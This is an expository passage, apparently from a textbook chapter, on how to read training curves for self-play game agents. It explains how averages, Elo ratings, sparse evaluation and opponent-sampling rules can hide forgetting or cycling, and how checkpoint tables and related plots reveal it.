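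Training loss can be even more misleading. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* describes a system that at one point used training loss to decide when a larger network should replace the smaller one generating games. The larger network reached a lower loss partly because it had trained for longer on the same stored positions. The controller promoted it, although it was about 270 Elo points weaker. After that, a candidate had to score at least 48% in two consecutive matches against the active network to be promoted.

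Loss can also stay low when the network has learned nothing useful. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, the first three attempts to train QZero ended with a network that gave identical outputs and never recovered. The network was learning to predict its own later estimates, which is easy when they are all the same, and the loss stayed low throughout.

Entropy falls in healthy runs and in some failing ones, so a fall alone doesn't show that a run is healthy. Ota and colleagues tested a version of their algorithm without the bonus for randomness on Animal Shogi. Its entropy dropped quickly to almost zero, while its win rate against a fixed opponent rose to 75% and then declined. The speed of the fall was a warning, but a developer would have needed to know how fast entropy falls in a good run to recognize it.

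### How averages hide a lost opponent

A developer who tests against many opponents usually plots their average. Suppose an agent beats each of 20 frozen opponents 80% of the time. After more training, it beats 19 of them 86% of the time and the last one only 20% of the time. The average is now

$$\frac{19 \times 86 + 20}{20} = 82.7\%.$$

The curve rises by 2.7 points, even though the agent has forgotten how to beat one opponent. If all 20 opponents have the same fixed Elo rating, the agent's rating rises by about 31 points.

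The loss can go unnoticed even if the other results don't improve. If the agent still beats the other 19 opponents 80% of the time, the average falls to 77%. With 10 games per opponent, the standard error of that average is about 2.8 points, so the drop looks like noise. In general, a drop of $d$ points against one of $n$ opponents lowers the average by $d/n$, so the same drop is harder to notice in a larger pool.

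Averaging over the two sides of an asymmetric game can also hide a decline on one side. In *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut*, Lees and Matiisen (2026) trained a program on a historical board game in which 16 attackers try to capture a king while 8 defenders help him escape. Its Elo rating grew steadily over 100 iterations, to 1,235 points above the untrained network. For the first 75 iterations, the program won roughly 70–80% of its test games against past checkpoints with either side. By the end, it was winning 86% as attacker but only 52% as defender. The average of the two is 69%, so a combined curve would have shown a slight dip at most.

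The defender's decline, which is visible only in the separate curves, doesn't prove forgetting, because the past checkpoints in the pool may have become better attackers. Lees and Matiisen suggest that the rules favor the attacker or that defending is harder to learn.

QZero's progress curve has a different problem, because it plots a sum. For each past network, the system keeps the results of the last 10 games against the latest network, then adds up the win rates across all past networks. The curve is nearly a straight line, which the developers took as a sign of steady improvement. But if the pool of past networks grows at a steady pace, any constant average win rate, even 50%, gives a rising straight line. An agent circling in the disc game would produce almost the same curve. The line is therefore poor evidence of improvement, although QZero very probably did improve, since it reached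 the rank of 5 dan against humans on an online platform.

Smoothing averages a curve over time, so it can hide a temporary lapse. If an agent's win rate against one opponent drops from 80% to 20% for five evaluations and then recovers, a moving average over 50 evaluations never falls below 74%. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* plots the raw values of its training losses behind the smoothed line.

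Averaging over seeds (repeated runs that differ only in their random numbers) can hide a failure that happens in every run. Suppose each of five runs has an 80% win rate against the same opponent, except during a different fifth of training for each run, when it drops to 20%. The mean stays at 68% throughout. *ShuttleArena* draws a faint line for each of its five seeds under the mean, so readers can check for this.

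Sparse evaluation misses whatever happens between tests. Lees and Matiisen tested their program every five iterations, against four opponents drawn from a pool of up to ten. Suppose the pool held ten opponents and the program forgot how to play one of them for three iterations. A test would fall within those iterations 60% of the time and include the forgotten opponent 40% of the time, so the chance of playing that opponent during the lapse is 24%. Tests can also miss a regular cycle if the interval between them matches the cycle's length. Cartlidge and Bullock evolved rock-paper-scissors players whose strategies repeated about every 40 generations. Testing those players only every 40 generations would have shown hardly any change.

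In *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, Bader-Natal and Pollack also argue that averaging each generation's results makes cycling and most other trends harder to see. They instead compare the newest population with the oldest one still in storage. This shows long-term direction better, but it can miss a lapse between the two endpoints.

### What goes wrong with Elo

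Many developers prefer Elo to a raw win rate because it adjusts for opponents' strength. This adjustment relies on a model of how results against different opponents relate to each other, and it can fail in several ways.

Chaining ratings through successive versions is the riskiest method. The sum of the rating gaps can climb while the agent cycles through the same strategies, as in the disc game. Sampling errors also accumulate, even in a transitive game. A 400-game match between nearly equal players measures their rating gap with a standard error of about 17 points. If the errors are independent, the sum over 100 such matches has a standard error of about 170 points.

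Fitting all the ratings together in a tournament avoids chaining them, but makes each rating depend on which other agents took part. In preliminary experiments, Ota and colleagues found that the ratings of unchanged agents could vary significantly when the set of evaluated agents changed. For their published curves, they therefore fixed one baseline program at 1,000 points and converted each agent's win rate against it into a rating. These ratings don't depend on the other agents, but the curve contains exactly the same information as the win rate against that one program.

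*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) uses three agents to show why Elo ratings depend on which agents are in the pool. A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. No set of Elo ratings can reproduce all three win rates, because the first two imply that A beats C only about 57% of the time. The fitted ratings can only approximate the win rates, and adding identical copies of B changes the fit. The table gives the predictions from a tournament in which each pair plays equally often.

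| Pair | Actual win rate | Elo prediction | Elo prediction with ten copies of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 67% | 58% |
| B against C | 52% | 64% | 55% |
| A against C | 90% | 78% | 62% |

No agent has changed and no new strategy has entered the pool, but the error for A against C has grown from 12 points to 28. Self-play pools contain many near-copies, because checkpoints saved a short time apart play almost alike. Saving more checkpoints from one phase of training can therefore shift the ratings of agents from every other phase.

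Elo can also put agents in the wrong order when there is no cycle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand et al.) shows this with a family of three-player games. For example, suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. A is the best player in the sense that it beats everyone. But in a round-robin tournament, B scores 69.5% and A only 60%, so Elo ranks B higher. A run that moved from A to B would show a rising Elo curve, even though the new version loses 60% of its games to the old one.

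An agent that trains to maximize its rating could make these distortions worse. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated this for language models in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, representing each model as a list of skill levels. In each round they added a new model that would top the Elo ranking on a set of test prompts. Over 32 trials, the models increasingly specialized in the skills that the prompts tested most often, because improving those raised the average result fastest. By the same reasoning, a rating against a pool dominated by one style of play probably rewards mostly beating that style.

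Some researchers try to make ratings more meaningful by tying them to an outside standard. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) does this for the board game Hex, which the program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. It sets perfect play at zero Elo, so every rating shows the distance from perfect play. But it says Elo's central limitation is its assumption of transitivity, and a fixed zero point doesn't remove that assumption.

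Elo still often works well in practice. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that many real datasets deviate significantly from Elo's assumptions and that players' skills shift over time, but Elo still predicted results well. *Game Arena* (2026) found a strict ranking with no cycles in 31,472 games between language models of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. Samples of only 1,000 games from the same data contained about two cycles each on average, so some of the cycles found in small tournaments are probably noise.

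However, a rating that predicts win rates well on average doesn't rule out forgetting. In the example with 20 opponents, a rating that predicts a win rate of 82.7% against each of them is off by about 3 percentage points for 19 opponents and by 63 for the one the agent has forgotten how to beat.

### Falling and jagged curves

Falling curves are ambiguous for the same reasons. If an agent gains 50 Elo points while its opponent gains 100, its win rate falls from 50% to 43%, although it has become stronger. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) therefore regularly tested each run against opponents from all eight runs, playing 16 games against each opponent.

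A jagged curve can also reflect progress. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that evolves game-playing programs against increasingly strong opponents. To advance to the next stage, a program has to win at least 60% of a fresh set of games and show a statistically significant improvement. Returns then fall because the new opponents are harder, so the curve may have a sawtooth shape, with a drop at each advance.

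In games with draws, better play can reduce the number of wins. *PyTAG* reports that the self-play win rate in tic-tac-toe falls to nearly zero as the agents improve, because skilled players draw. Counting each draw as half a win would instead produce a flat line at 50%.

A developer who stops a run because the score has dropped may be discarding an agent that has not gotten worse. It makes sense to first check whether the opponents changed at the same time, and to replay the games against an opponent that stayed the same.

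### Are relative scores meaningless?

Cartlidge and Bullock call plots of an agent's success against its current opponents "effectively meaningless", because an observer can't tell from them whether the agents are progressing, cycling or drifting at random.

In their rock-paper-scissors experiment, two populations of 20 players evolved for 256 generations. Each player had fixed probabilities of choosing rock, paper and scissors, and those who scored best against the other population had the most offspring. Both populations kept adapting successfully to their current opponents, but neither improved in any lasting way. Someone who knew nothing about the game and saw only the scores over time could not have told this from real progress.

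The claim is too strong as a general statement, though. If one side starts to win nearly every game, the plot shows what Cartlidge and Bullock themselves call disengagement. One population has moved so far ahead that the results no longer distinguish its better opponents from its worse ones. In Tablut, the attacker's share of self-play wins reached about 65%, which showed an imbalance between the sides. A steady lead over each previous checkpoint is also evidence of improvement if a developer has good reason to think that the game is almost transitive.

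The criticism doesn't apply to results against a frozen opponent. Bader-Natal and Pollack say that two results are comparable only if either the agent or the opponent is held constant, and here the opponent is the same at every point on the curve.

### What separate curves can establish

When the opponent is frozen, a change in the win rate beyond sampling error means that the agent has become better or worse at beating it. Ota and colleagues plotted results from 1,024 games against a fixed, previously trained opponent, which keeps the standard error of each run's win rate below 1.6 percentage points. Because the opponent hadn't changed, they could tell that the Animal Shogi agent without a randomness bonus had become worse at beating it after reaching a 75% win rate.

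Separate curves for each frozen opponent rule out forgetting of those opponents, within sampling error, if none of the curves falls. The likelihood ratio is now small because if the agent had forgotten one of them, the curve for that opponent would visibly fall. In the example with 20 opponents, one curve would fall from 80% to 20%. With 100 games per point, an 80% win rate has a margin of error of about ±8 points, so that fall is too large to be noise.

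Smaller losses take more games to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in win rate from 80% to 70%, a developer needs about 290 games at each of the two checkpoints. Testing many opponents also produces false alarms. With 20 opponents and 100 checkpoints there are 2,000 comparisons, so a test with a 5% false-positive rate would produce about 100 false alarms if no win rate had changed. A developer can check a suspicious result by replaying that pairing with new games before drawing any conclusion.

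A single curve of the agent's lowest win rate against any opponent would show the fall to 20%, but it also requires enough games against each opponent. If the agent's true win rate is 80% against all 20 opponents and it plays each of them 10 times, the lowest observed win rate will be 50% or less about half the time.

The games also have to differ. If two programs always choose the same move in the same position, a thousand games from one starting position contain no more information than one game from each side. Ota and colleagues had the tested agent always play its preferred move, but the games varied because the fixed opponent sampled its moves from its move probabilities.

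Even a complete set of such curves covers only the opponents, checkpoints and playing conditions that the developer tested. An agent may match an opponent at 64 searches per move and do worse at 400. The curves also don't show how the agent would do against other opponents, particularly if the developer used the results to guide training. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) rates game-playing programs in 12 games against frozen pools of opponents. It warns that its results don't measure performance against unseen opponents, because the same ratings were used as feedback to improve the programs. Those ratings can still show whether a program beats the pool, but to find out whether it has overfitted to the pool, a developer needs opponents that played no part in its training or selection.

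## Forgetting and the table of checkpoints

The checkpoints of a self-play run can serve as frozen opponents. A developer can play them against one another to find out which earlier versions the current agent has forgotten how to beat, and roughly when it forgot.

### How much an agent has forgotten

Let $w(t,j)$ be the win rate of checkpoint $t$ against a frozen opponent $j$. The forgetting of opponent $j$ at time $t$ is the best win rate that any checkpoint so far had against $j$, minus the present one:

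$$F_j(t) = \max_{s \le t} w(s,j) - w(t,j).$$

Forgetting against $j$ is zero if the present checkpoint does as well against $j$ as any earlier checkpoint. In the first disc-game run, checkpoint 3 wins 90% of its games against the starting agent and checkpoint 9 wins 10%, so forgetting at checkpoint 9 is 80 percentage points.

Comparing an agent's result with its best earlier result, not just with the previous checkpoint, also reveals slow losses. If its win rate against $j$ falls by one percentage point per checkpoint, the change between neighboring checkpoints is hard to notice, but after 40 checkpoints $F_j$ is 40 points.

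Noise inflates the measure because the measure includes a maximum over checkpoints. Suppose 50 checkpoints all have a true win rate of 50% against $j$, and each plays 30 games. The luckiest will score about 70%, so the measured forgetting will average about 20 points even though nothing was forgotten. A developer can avoid most of this bias by replaying the best checkpoint against $j$ and using only the new games to estimate its win rate.

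Even a true drop in win rate can accompany an improvement in play. A rock-paper-scissors agent that always plays paper wins every game against an opponent that always plays rock. If it then learns to mix the three moves evenly, it scores only 50% against that opponent. This counts as 50 points of forgetting, but the agent has become impossible to exploit. Forgetting in the strict sense requires a present win rate below 50%, so that threshold matters as well as the size of the drop.

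### Why agents forget

One cause of forgetting is interference. A neural network uses the same parameters in every situation, so an update that improves its play in some positions can change its play in others. While an old opponent still appears in training, losses to it lead to updates that correct this. Once that opponent stops appearing, new learning can overwrite the old skill. This is a failure of the learner, because a network with better parameters could have kept the old skill while learning the new one.

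The other cause is incentive, because the old skill no longer helps the agent beat its current opponents, or even makes it lose games. An agent in the disc game consists of just two coordinates and has no network in which skills could interfere. It still forgets, because the change that helps it most against its current opponent makes it worse against older ones.

Simione and Nolfi (2019), who evolved simulated predator and prey robots, explain in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* how incentives can take two populations back to where they began. Suppose the predators use strategy A, which works against the prey's strategy B. The prey switch to a similar strategy C, which works against A, and the predators respond with D, which works against C. If B happens to work against D, the prey go back to B and the predators go back to A, even though each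 switch improves results against the current opponents.

Incentives produce such cycles in nature too. Cartlidge and Bullock describe three types of male side-blotched lizard. Orange-throated males overpower blue-throated males, yellow-throated males mate in secret with the orange-throated males' females, and blue-throated males guard their mates against yellow-throated males. Over six years of observation, the frequencies of the three types rose and fell in turn.

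To investigate the cause of forgetting, a developer can copy the latest checkpoint and train the copy against a mixture of old and present opponents. If the copy recovers the old skill without getting worse against present opponents, one network can hold both skills, which suggests that interference caused the forgetting. If every improvement against the old opponent comes with more losses to the present ones, the two skills conflict. The conflict may come from the game itself or from a network too small to hold both skills, and repeating the test with a larger network would help distinguish between these explanations.

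Even without forgetting, a win rate can fall because the opponent has improved, as the attackers in the Tablut pool perhaps did. Opponent $j$ must be frozen to rule this out.

Or the network may have lost the ability to learn. An agent that has only forgotten an opponent can relearn how to beat it, so the developer can test for this by training the checkpoint against that opponent alone and comparing it with a new network given the same training. If the new network learns to win and the checkpoint doesn't, the problem is more serious than forgetting. Early attempts to train QZero failed in this way.

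Learning can also stall through disengagement, when one side wins nearly every game. In one of Cartlidge and Bullock's rock-paper-scissors experiments, the best player in one population played rock at generation 23 while the best in the other played paper. The first population drifted until it discovered scissors at generation 37. Disengaged players can still improve, and weaker opponents would let them start learning again.

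### How to read a checkpoint table

A checkpoint table gives the win rate of every checkpoint against every other, with $w(i,j)$, the win rate of checkpoint $i$ against checkpoint $j$, in row $i$ and column $j$. In a symmetric game, $w(j,i) = 1 - w(i,j)$, so the half above the diagonal can be calculated from the half below it. A game with two different roles, such as attacker and defender, needs both halves, because checkpoint 5 attacking checkpoint 2 is a different matchup from checkpoint 2 attacking checkpoint 5.

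Each row of the table shows one version of the agent against many opponents, and each column shows successive versions against one frozen opponent. Reading down a column therefore gives the win-rate curve against that opponent. The agent's forgetting of opponent $j$ is the highest win rate so far in column $j$ minus the win rate in that column's current row.

If a run makes steady progress, all values below the diagonal exceed 50%, and they usually rise with distance from it because the agent beats its oldest versions most often. A lost skill appears as a patch of low values in this region. In the following invented example, checkpoints 5 and 6 have forgotten how to beat checkpoint 2.

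| | vs. 1 | vs. 2 | vs. 3 | vs. 4 | vs. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 2 | 65% | | | | |
| Checkpoint 3 | 75% | 65% | | | |
| Checkpoint 4 | 82% | 75% | 65% | | |
| Checkpoint 5 | 87% | 30% | 75% | 65% | |
| Checkpoint 6 | 90% | 35% | 82% | 75% | 65% |

At checkpoint 6, the forgetting of checkpoint 2 is 75 − 35 = 40 percentage points. A curve of win rates against the previous checkpoint stays level because it uses only the values next to the diagonal, which are all 65%. Ratings chained from those matches rise by about 108 points per checkpoint. The last row averages 69%, which also looks healthy.

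A regular cycle produces diagonal bands, because each result depends only on how many checkpoints separate the two agents. This is every third checkpoint of the first disc-game run:

| | vs. 0 | vs. 3 | vs. 6 | vs. 9 | vs. 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 3 | 90% | | | | |
| Checkpoint 6 | 50% | 90% | | | |
| Checkpoint 9 | 10% | 50% | 90% | | |
| Checkpoint 12 | 50% | 10% | 50% | 90% | |
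| Checkpoint 15 | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 90% |

A single row of low values means one checkpoint was bad against almost every opponent, perhaps because of a brief lapse or a bug. A single column of low values means one old checkpoint has a style that later versions never learned to counter.

Researchers often summarize the table by treating it as a game in which two players each pick a checkpoint and the table gives their chances of winning. The Nash equilibrium of this game assigns each checkpoint a weight, the probability with which a player should pick it. If the latest checkpoint beats all the others, it gets all the weight. In the example with six checkpoints, checkpoint 6 beats checkpoint 4, which beats checkpoint 2, which beats checkpoint 6. The equilibrium gives 38% each to checkpoints 2 and 6, 23% to checkpoint 4 and nothing to the rest. A large weight on an old checkpoint suggests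 that later versions have trouble beating it.

But the weights can change abruptly. If checkpoint 6 won 51% of its games against checkpoint 2 instead of 35%, it would beat every other checkpoint and get all the weight. The warning would disappear, although the agent's win rate against checkpoint 2 would still have fallen from 75% to 51%.

### Five training methods in repeated rock-paper-scissors

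Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, used checkpoint tables to compare several ways of choosing opponents. Their agents played ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors, each remembering the last three rounds, and the higher total won. Memory allows a little skill because a player can notice and exploit the opponent's habits, but the game remains strongly cyclic.

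Each method trained a small network with PPO for 12,800 games and saved a checkpoint after every update, for a total of 100 checkpoints. Each pair of checkpoints then played 30 games. One of the methods, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps a table of results among its saved agents, calculates equilibrium weights from the table, and trains the agent against opponents drawn with those weights. In this experiment, PSRO saved a new opponent only when the agent had won 72% of 50 games.

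| Training opponents | Pattern in the checkpoint table |
|---|---|
| Latest version only (naive self-play) | Beats the previous version, then alternates between wins and losses further back |
| All past versions, with recent ones much more likely | Cycles much like naive self-play |
| The more recent half of past versions | Beats versions in that half, loses to those just before it |
| All past versions, equally likely | Beats most earlier versions |
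| PSRO | Mostly improves, but later versions lose to a group of earlier ones |

Naive self-play thus behaved as expected from the disc game. The agent kept learning to beat its previous version, as seen in the values next to the diagonal, but the values further away showed no lasting improvement. The equilibrium weights were spread over many checkpoints, with none above about 3%.

Under half-history training, a checkpoint such as 80 would typically beat checkpoints 40 to 79 and lose to those just before 40. The agent had trained against those earlier checkpoints until shortly before, so it lost the ability to beat them soon after they left the pool. A curve of its win rate against the current pool would have looked healthy throughout, because the pool no longer contained the opponents it had forgotten how to beat.

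Training against the full history came close to the pattern of steady progress, and the latest checkpoints always had the largest equilibrium weights. With PSRO, checkpoints after the 37th lost to checkpoints 20 to 26, and these losses grew as training went on. The 34th checkpoint had the largest weight, but Hernandez and colleagues warn against concluding that the 66 later ones were weaker. When they included only the first 92 checkpoints, the 92nd had the largest weight, about 3%, and adding the last eight cut its weight to about 1%.

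Single values in the table are unreliable. With 30 games per pair, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about ±18 points. If all 100 checkpoints were equally good, about 200 of the 4,950 pairs would show a win rate of at most 30% or at least 70%. Large patches are much more reliable. A block of 10 by 10 values rests on 3,000 games, so its average has a margin of error of under 2 points. The losses just outside the half-history pool formed a long band, which chance results in separate pairs would be unlikely to produce.

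Each table also comes from a single training run, a weakness that more games can't fix. Hernandez and colleagues say the run shown is representative of many, but give no figures for the others. The tables are good evidence of what happened in these runs, but weaker evidence that PSRO, for example, usually forgets in this way.

The journal version of the study, Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2022), adds Connect Four, which is much more transitive. In that game, naive self-play improved slowly and showed no clear cycle. Most win rates were near 50%, and later checkpoints averaged 53% against earlier ones. Full-history training again came closest to steady progress, and the last 7 of its 60 checkpoints held 49% of the equilibrium weight.

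Half-history training, however, again produced a band of losses just outside the pool, which surprised the researchers. Eight old checkpoints, 12 to 19, together held 27% of the equilibrium weight. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that Connect Four may itself contain cycles, which would make incentive the cause of forgetting, or that the neural network may create them, which would make interference the cause. They also point out that once an opponent has left the pool, nothing in training maintains the agent's performance against it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, but it shows that forgetting can occur even in a fairly transitive game.

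### Earlier versions of the table

Researchers who evolve competing populations have used such tables since the 1990s. In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced the CIAO plot, short for "current individual versus ancestral opponents", to study simulated pursuers and evaders. After a run, they played the best individual of each generation against the best opponent from every earlier generation. They drew the results as a triangle of cells in shades of gray. They expected steady progress to appear as a smooth gradient from dark to light, and cycling as diagonal bands.

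Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano's 1998 master tournament extends this to later generations. The best individual of every generation plays the best opponent of every generation, so the results fill a whole square. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, describe the square as two CIAO triangles, one for each population, joined along the diagonal. They add that in practice the squares are often so disorderly that they are hard to interpret.

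The dominance tournament replaces the square table with a list. The list starts with the best individual of the first generation, and the best of each later generation joins only if it beats every individual already on the list. This takes far fewer games than a master tournament, because each newcomer plays only the individuals on the list. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2011) used this method in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* to monitor evolving controllers for dueling robots.

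A list like this can show that progress has stopped. In the first disc-game run, checkpoints 0 to 5 all qualify, but no later checkpoint beats all six, so the list stops growing. In the example with six checkpoints, the list ends at checkpoint 4 because both later ones lose to checkpoint 2. However, the method misses any loss to an opponent that isn't on the list. Miconi and Channon note that an individual on the list may lose to earlier ones that never qualified, which the method treats as oddities comparable to parasites. A developer who wants to know whether the agent has forgotten anything needs to count those losses.

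### Tartan plots

Cliff and Miller's ideal patterns were rare in the 22 CIAO plots that Cartlidge and Bullock collected from the literature. Eight plots showed smooth progress, four showed hardly any pattern, and ten looked like tartan, an irregular patchwork of lines and rectangles. None had regular bands. Some researchers had taken tartan as evidence of cycling, so Cartlidge and Bullock tested whether that was justified.

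In their first experiment, rock-paper-scissors players with fixed move probabilities cycled regularly. The plot contained diagonal bands, but they became fully clear only after image processing.

In a second experiment, each player was a small network of states. The current state determined its move, and the opponent's move determined the next state. One mutation could now transform a player's behavior or leave it unchanged, so the populations stayed the same for a while and then changed suddenly. The plot was tartan. But an "event plot", which marked when the best players of each population mostly chose certain moves, revealed a cycle of irregular length. Whenever the best player in population B favored rock, population A's best player later favored paper. (In two of eight cases, A turned to paper without B having favored rock first.)

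The third experiment kept these players but removed selection, so every player was equally likely to reproduce whatever its score. The populations drifted at random, and the plot again looked like tartan. The event plot showed no repeated order. A researcher therefore can't tell from a tartan pattern alone whether a population is cycling irregularly or drifting at random.

Cartlidge and Bullock think irregular cycles are the norm, because the time it takes to discover a counter-strategy varies. A fourth experiment fits this explanation. They simulated three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*, each of which displaces one of the others, on a grid where all three were always present somewhere, so no counter-strategy had to be discovered. The plot for one small region of the grid had clear diagonal bands.

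Their objection limits what one can infer about causes from a table, but it matters less for detecting forgetting. If an agent once won 80% of its games against a frozen opponent and now wins 20%, it has lost that skill, whether it is cycling or drifting. The cause matters when the developer decides what to do, because a cycling agent still learns from its opponents, while a drifting one no longer gets a useful signal.

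The same ambiguity affects other plots of training. Hernandez and colleagues also drew the agent's games as paths on a two-dimensional map, with separate regions for players that favor rock, paper or scissors. They described the path of naive self-play as cyclic in 2020 and as erratic in the journal version. An event plot avoids some of this guesswork, but the developer must know in advance which behaviors to look for, which is much easier in rock-paper-scissors than in Go.

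### Smaller tables

A table of $n$ checkpoints with $m$ games per pair takes $m \times n(n-1)/2$ games, so doubling the number of checkpoints roughly quadruples the number of games. With 100 checkpoints and 30 games per pair, the table takes 148,500 games, nearly twelve times as many as Hernandez and colleagues used for training. That number is more modest for a large run such as AlphaGo Zero, which played as many games in about six training iterations. But reducing the margin of error to ±5 percentage points takes about 385 games per pair, or 1.9 million in total for 100 checkpoints, and a table of 1,000 checkpoints takes 15 million games even at 30 per pair.

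The simplest way to reduce the computation is to use fewer checkpoints. Miconi and Channon evolved simulated creatures, built from blocks, that competed for control of a cube. They took the champion of roughly every tenth generation, out of 500, and played these champions against each other. This reduced the table to 50 by 50 and the number of pairings by a factor of 100. They argue that this discards mainly short-term detail and makes long-term patterns easier to see.

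Their coarse tables did reveal lost skills and suggested reasons for the losses. In one run, the second population's champion at about generation 110 could beat every sampled champion from the first population's entire run. By about generation 120, selection had replaced it with a creature that did even better against the current opponent. The first population then found a counter to the newcomer and took the lead, although the discarded champion could have beaten that counter. Miconi and Channon call this over-specialization.

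In another run, a new champion in the first population beat everyone in the second. Selection in the second population then favored whichever creature lost to the champion by the smallest margin, even though that creature did badly against many older opponents. The paper calls this confusion. In both cases, the loss of ability came from what selection rewarded at the time, so both are forgetting by incentive.

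A coarse table can miss short lapses and hide cycles, just as sparse evaluation can. It can also make a cycle look like progress or decline. The disc-game run repeats every 12 checkpoints. If a developer keeps every 13th checkpoint, each one beats the previous one kept 70% of the time, so the run seems to be improving. If the developer keeps every 11th, each one wins only 30% of the time, and the run seems to be getting steadily worse. Irregular spacing makes these false trends unlikely.

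A developer who mainly wants to measure forgetting can also keep all the checkpoints and test them against fewer opponents. Playing 100 checkpoints against ten old ones takes at most 1,000 pairings instead of 4,950 and still gives a complete curve for each of the ten. The developer can then play more games to check any suspicious drops.

### Local, historical and global progress

Even a complete and precise table covers only the opponents from one run. Simione and Nolfi describe what it leaves out using Thomas Miconi's distinction between three kinds of progress. Local progress means doing better than earlier versions against current opponents. Historical progress means doing better against the opponents met so far in the run, and global progress means doing better against all possible opponents.

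A developer can check for local and historical progress by comparing two rows of the table over the same columns, since each check involves two agents playing the same opponents. The agent in the first disc-game run makes local progress at every step, because it wins 70% of its games against its predecessor, which wins only 50% against itself. But once it has gone around the circle, its average result against all the checkpoints so far stops improving, so it makes no lasting historical progress.

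An agent can make historical progress on average and still forget. In the example with six checkpoints, checkpoint 4 averages 55% against all six (counting 50% against itself), and checkpoint 6 averages 66%. Checkpoint 6 is better by this measure, despite 40 points of forgetting against checkpoint 2.

Researchers disagree about whether the table can also show global progress. Simione and Nolfi say that a master tournament can measure it, because earlier agents face opponents from later generations that they never met in training. Miconi and Channon argue that no table from a single run can establish that an agent is better in general. They found that some champions with perfect records in their own run did much worse against champions from other runs.

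Miconi and Channon have the stronger case. Later opponents test whether an early agent can handle something new, but they come from the same run and may share the same blind spots. The table also contains no later opponents for the last agent, which is usually the one a developer cares about most. A table can therefore mislead, as in Connect Four, where full-history training produced a more convincing record of progress than PSRO, but PSRO's agents did better when the two sets of agents played each other.

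## What training against earlier versions changes

The usual remedy for forgetting is to play some training games against saved checkpoints, so that losses to old opponents still lead to updates. Berner and colleagues wanted to prevent what they call "strategy collapse", which happens because an agent needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its immediate predecessor.

Training against earlier versions often reduces forgetting. But it also changes which opponents the training curve is based on, and it can weaken the agent if it learns little from games against old opponents.

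### Rules for choosing past opponents

The simplest rule picks every past version with equal probability. Bansal and colleagues made the range of versions adjustable by drawing the opponent's iteration uniformly between $\delta v$ and $v$, where $v$ is the latest iteration. Setting $\delta = 1$ gives naive self-play, $\delta = 0.5$ uses the newer half of the run, and $\delta = 0$ uses all of it.

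A uniform draw spends many games on opponents that the agent already beats easily. OpenAI Five's quality scores reduce this waste in the fifth of its games that it plays against past versions. A new version enters the pool with the highest score of any version there. Whenever the current agent beats version $i$, the system lowers that version's score:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i}.$$

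Here $N$ is the number of past versions, $p_i$ is the probability of picking version $i$, and $\eta$ is 0.01. Dividing by $p_i$ compensates for the system picking some versions more often than others. On average, each game against the pool lowers a version's score by $\eta/N$ times the agent's win rate against it, regardless of how often the system picks that version.

Scores never rise, so the rule can be slow to bring back an opponent that the agent has forgotten how to beat. Suppose the pool has 100 versions, and one has a score 3 points below the rest, so it is picked about one-twentieth as often as each of the others. If the agent forgets how to beat that version, it might win only 20% of their games while still winning 90% of its games with the others. The other scores then fall faster, which closes the gap by 0.00007 points per game on average. The system therefore needs about 43,000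 games against past versions before it picks the forgotten one as often as the rest. A large system plays that many games quickly, but a small run might end before then.

The scores determine which old versions the system picks as opponents, so the range of versions picked is another curve to watch. When the agent improves quickly, old versions soon lose their scores and the system picks mostly recent ones. When progress is slow, it picks from a much wider range. Berner and colleagues saw the range widen during training and took this as a sign that progress slowed after a warm-up period. But a wide range could also mean that the agent can no longer beat some old versions, because those keep their scores too.

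AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, uses current win rates instead. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, call the method prioritized fictitious self-play. If $x_B$ is the learning agent's win rate against a frozen opponent $B$, the system picks $B$ from the set of candidates $\mathcal{C}$ with probability

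$$P(B) = \frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}} f(x_C)}.$$

The weighting function $f$ determines which opponents get priority. AlphaStar's default is $f(x) = (1-x)^p$, which favors the opponents that beat the agent most often, and more strongly so for larger $p$. The alternative, $f(x) = x(1-x)$, favors opponents of about the agent's own strength. For a pool of four opponents, the rules share out the games like this:

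| Agent's win rate | Uniform | $(1-x)^2$ | $x(1-x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25% | 0.3% | 8% |
| 80% | 25% | 4% | 26% |
| 50% | 25% | 27% | 40% |
| 20% | 25% | 69% | 26% |

Vinyals and colleagues prefer the default because it pushes the agent to beat every opponent. Uniform sampling rewards a high average win rate, so an agent can ignore a rare but effective counter-strategy and still do well. But the default can waste games on opponents far too strong for the agent to learn from, so struggling agents use $x(1-x)$ instead.

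In the full system, AlphaStar's main agents play 35% of their games against the latest versions and 50% against opponents drawn from all past players by the prioritized rule. The other 15% are against former main agents that the learner can no longer beat and exploiters, agents trained to find its weaknesses. This requires up-to-date win rates for every pairing, so the system maintains something like a checkpoint table throughout training.

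### How the choice of opponents changes the curve

The agent in the table above wins 61% of its training games under uniform sampling, 53% under $x(1-x)$ and 31% under $(1-x)^2$. If a developer changes the sampling rule halfway through a run, the win-rate curve jumps even though the agent plays the same way.

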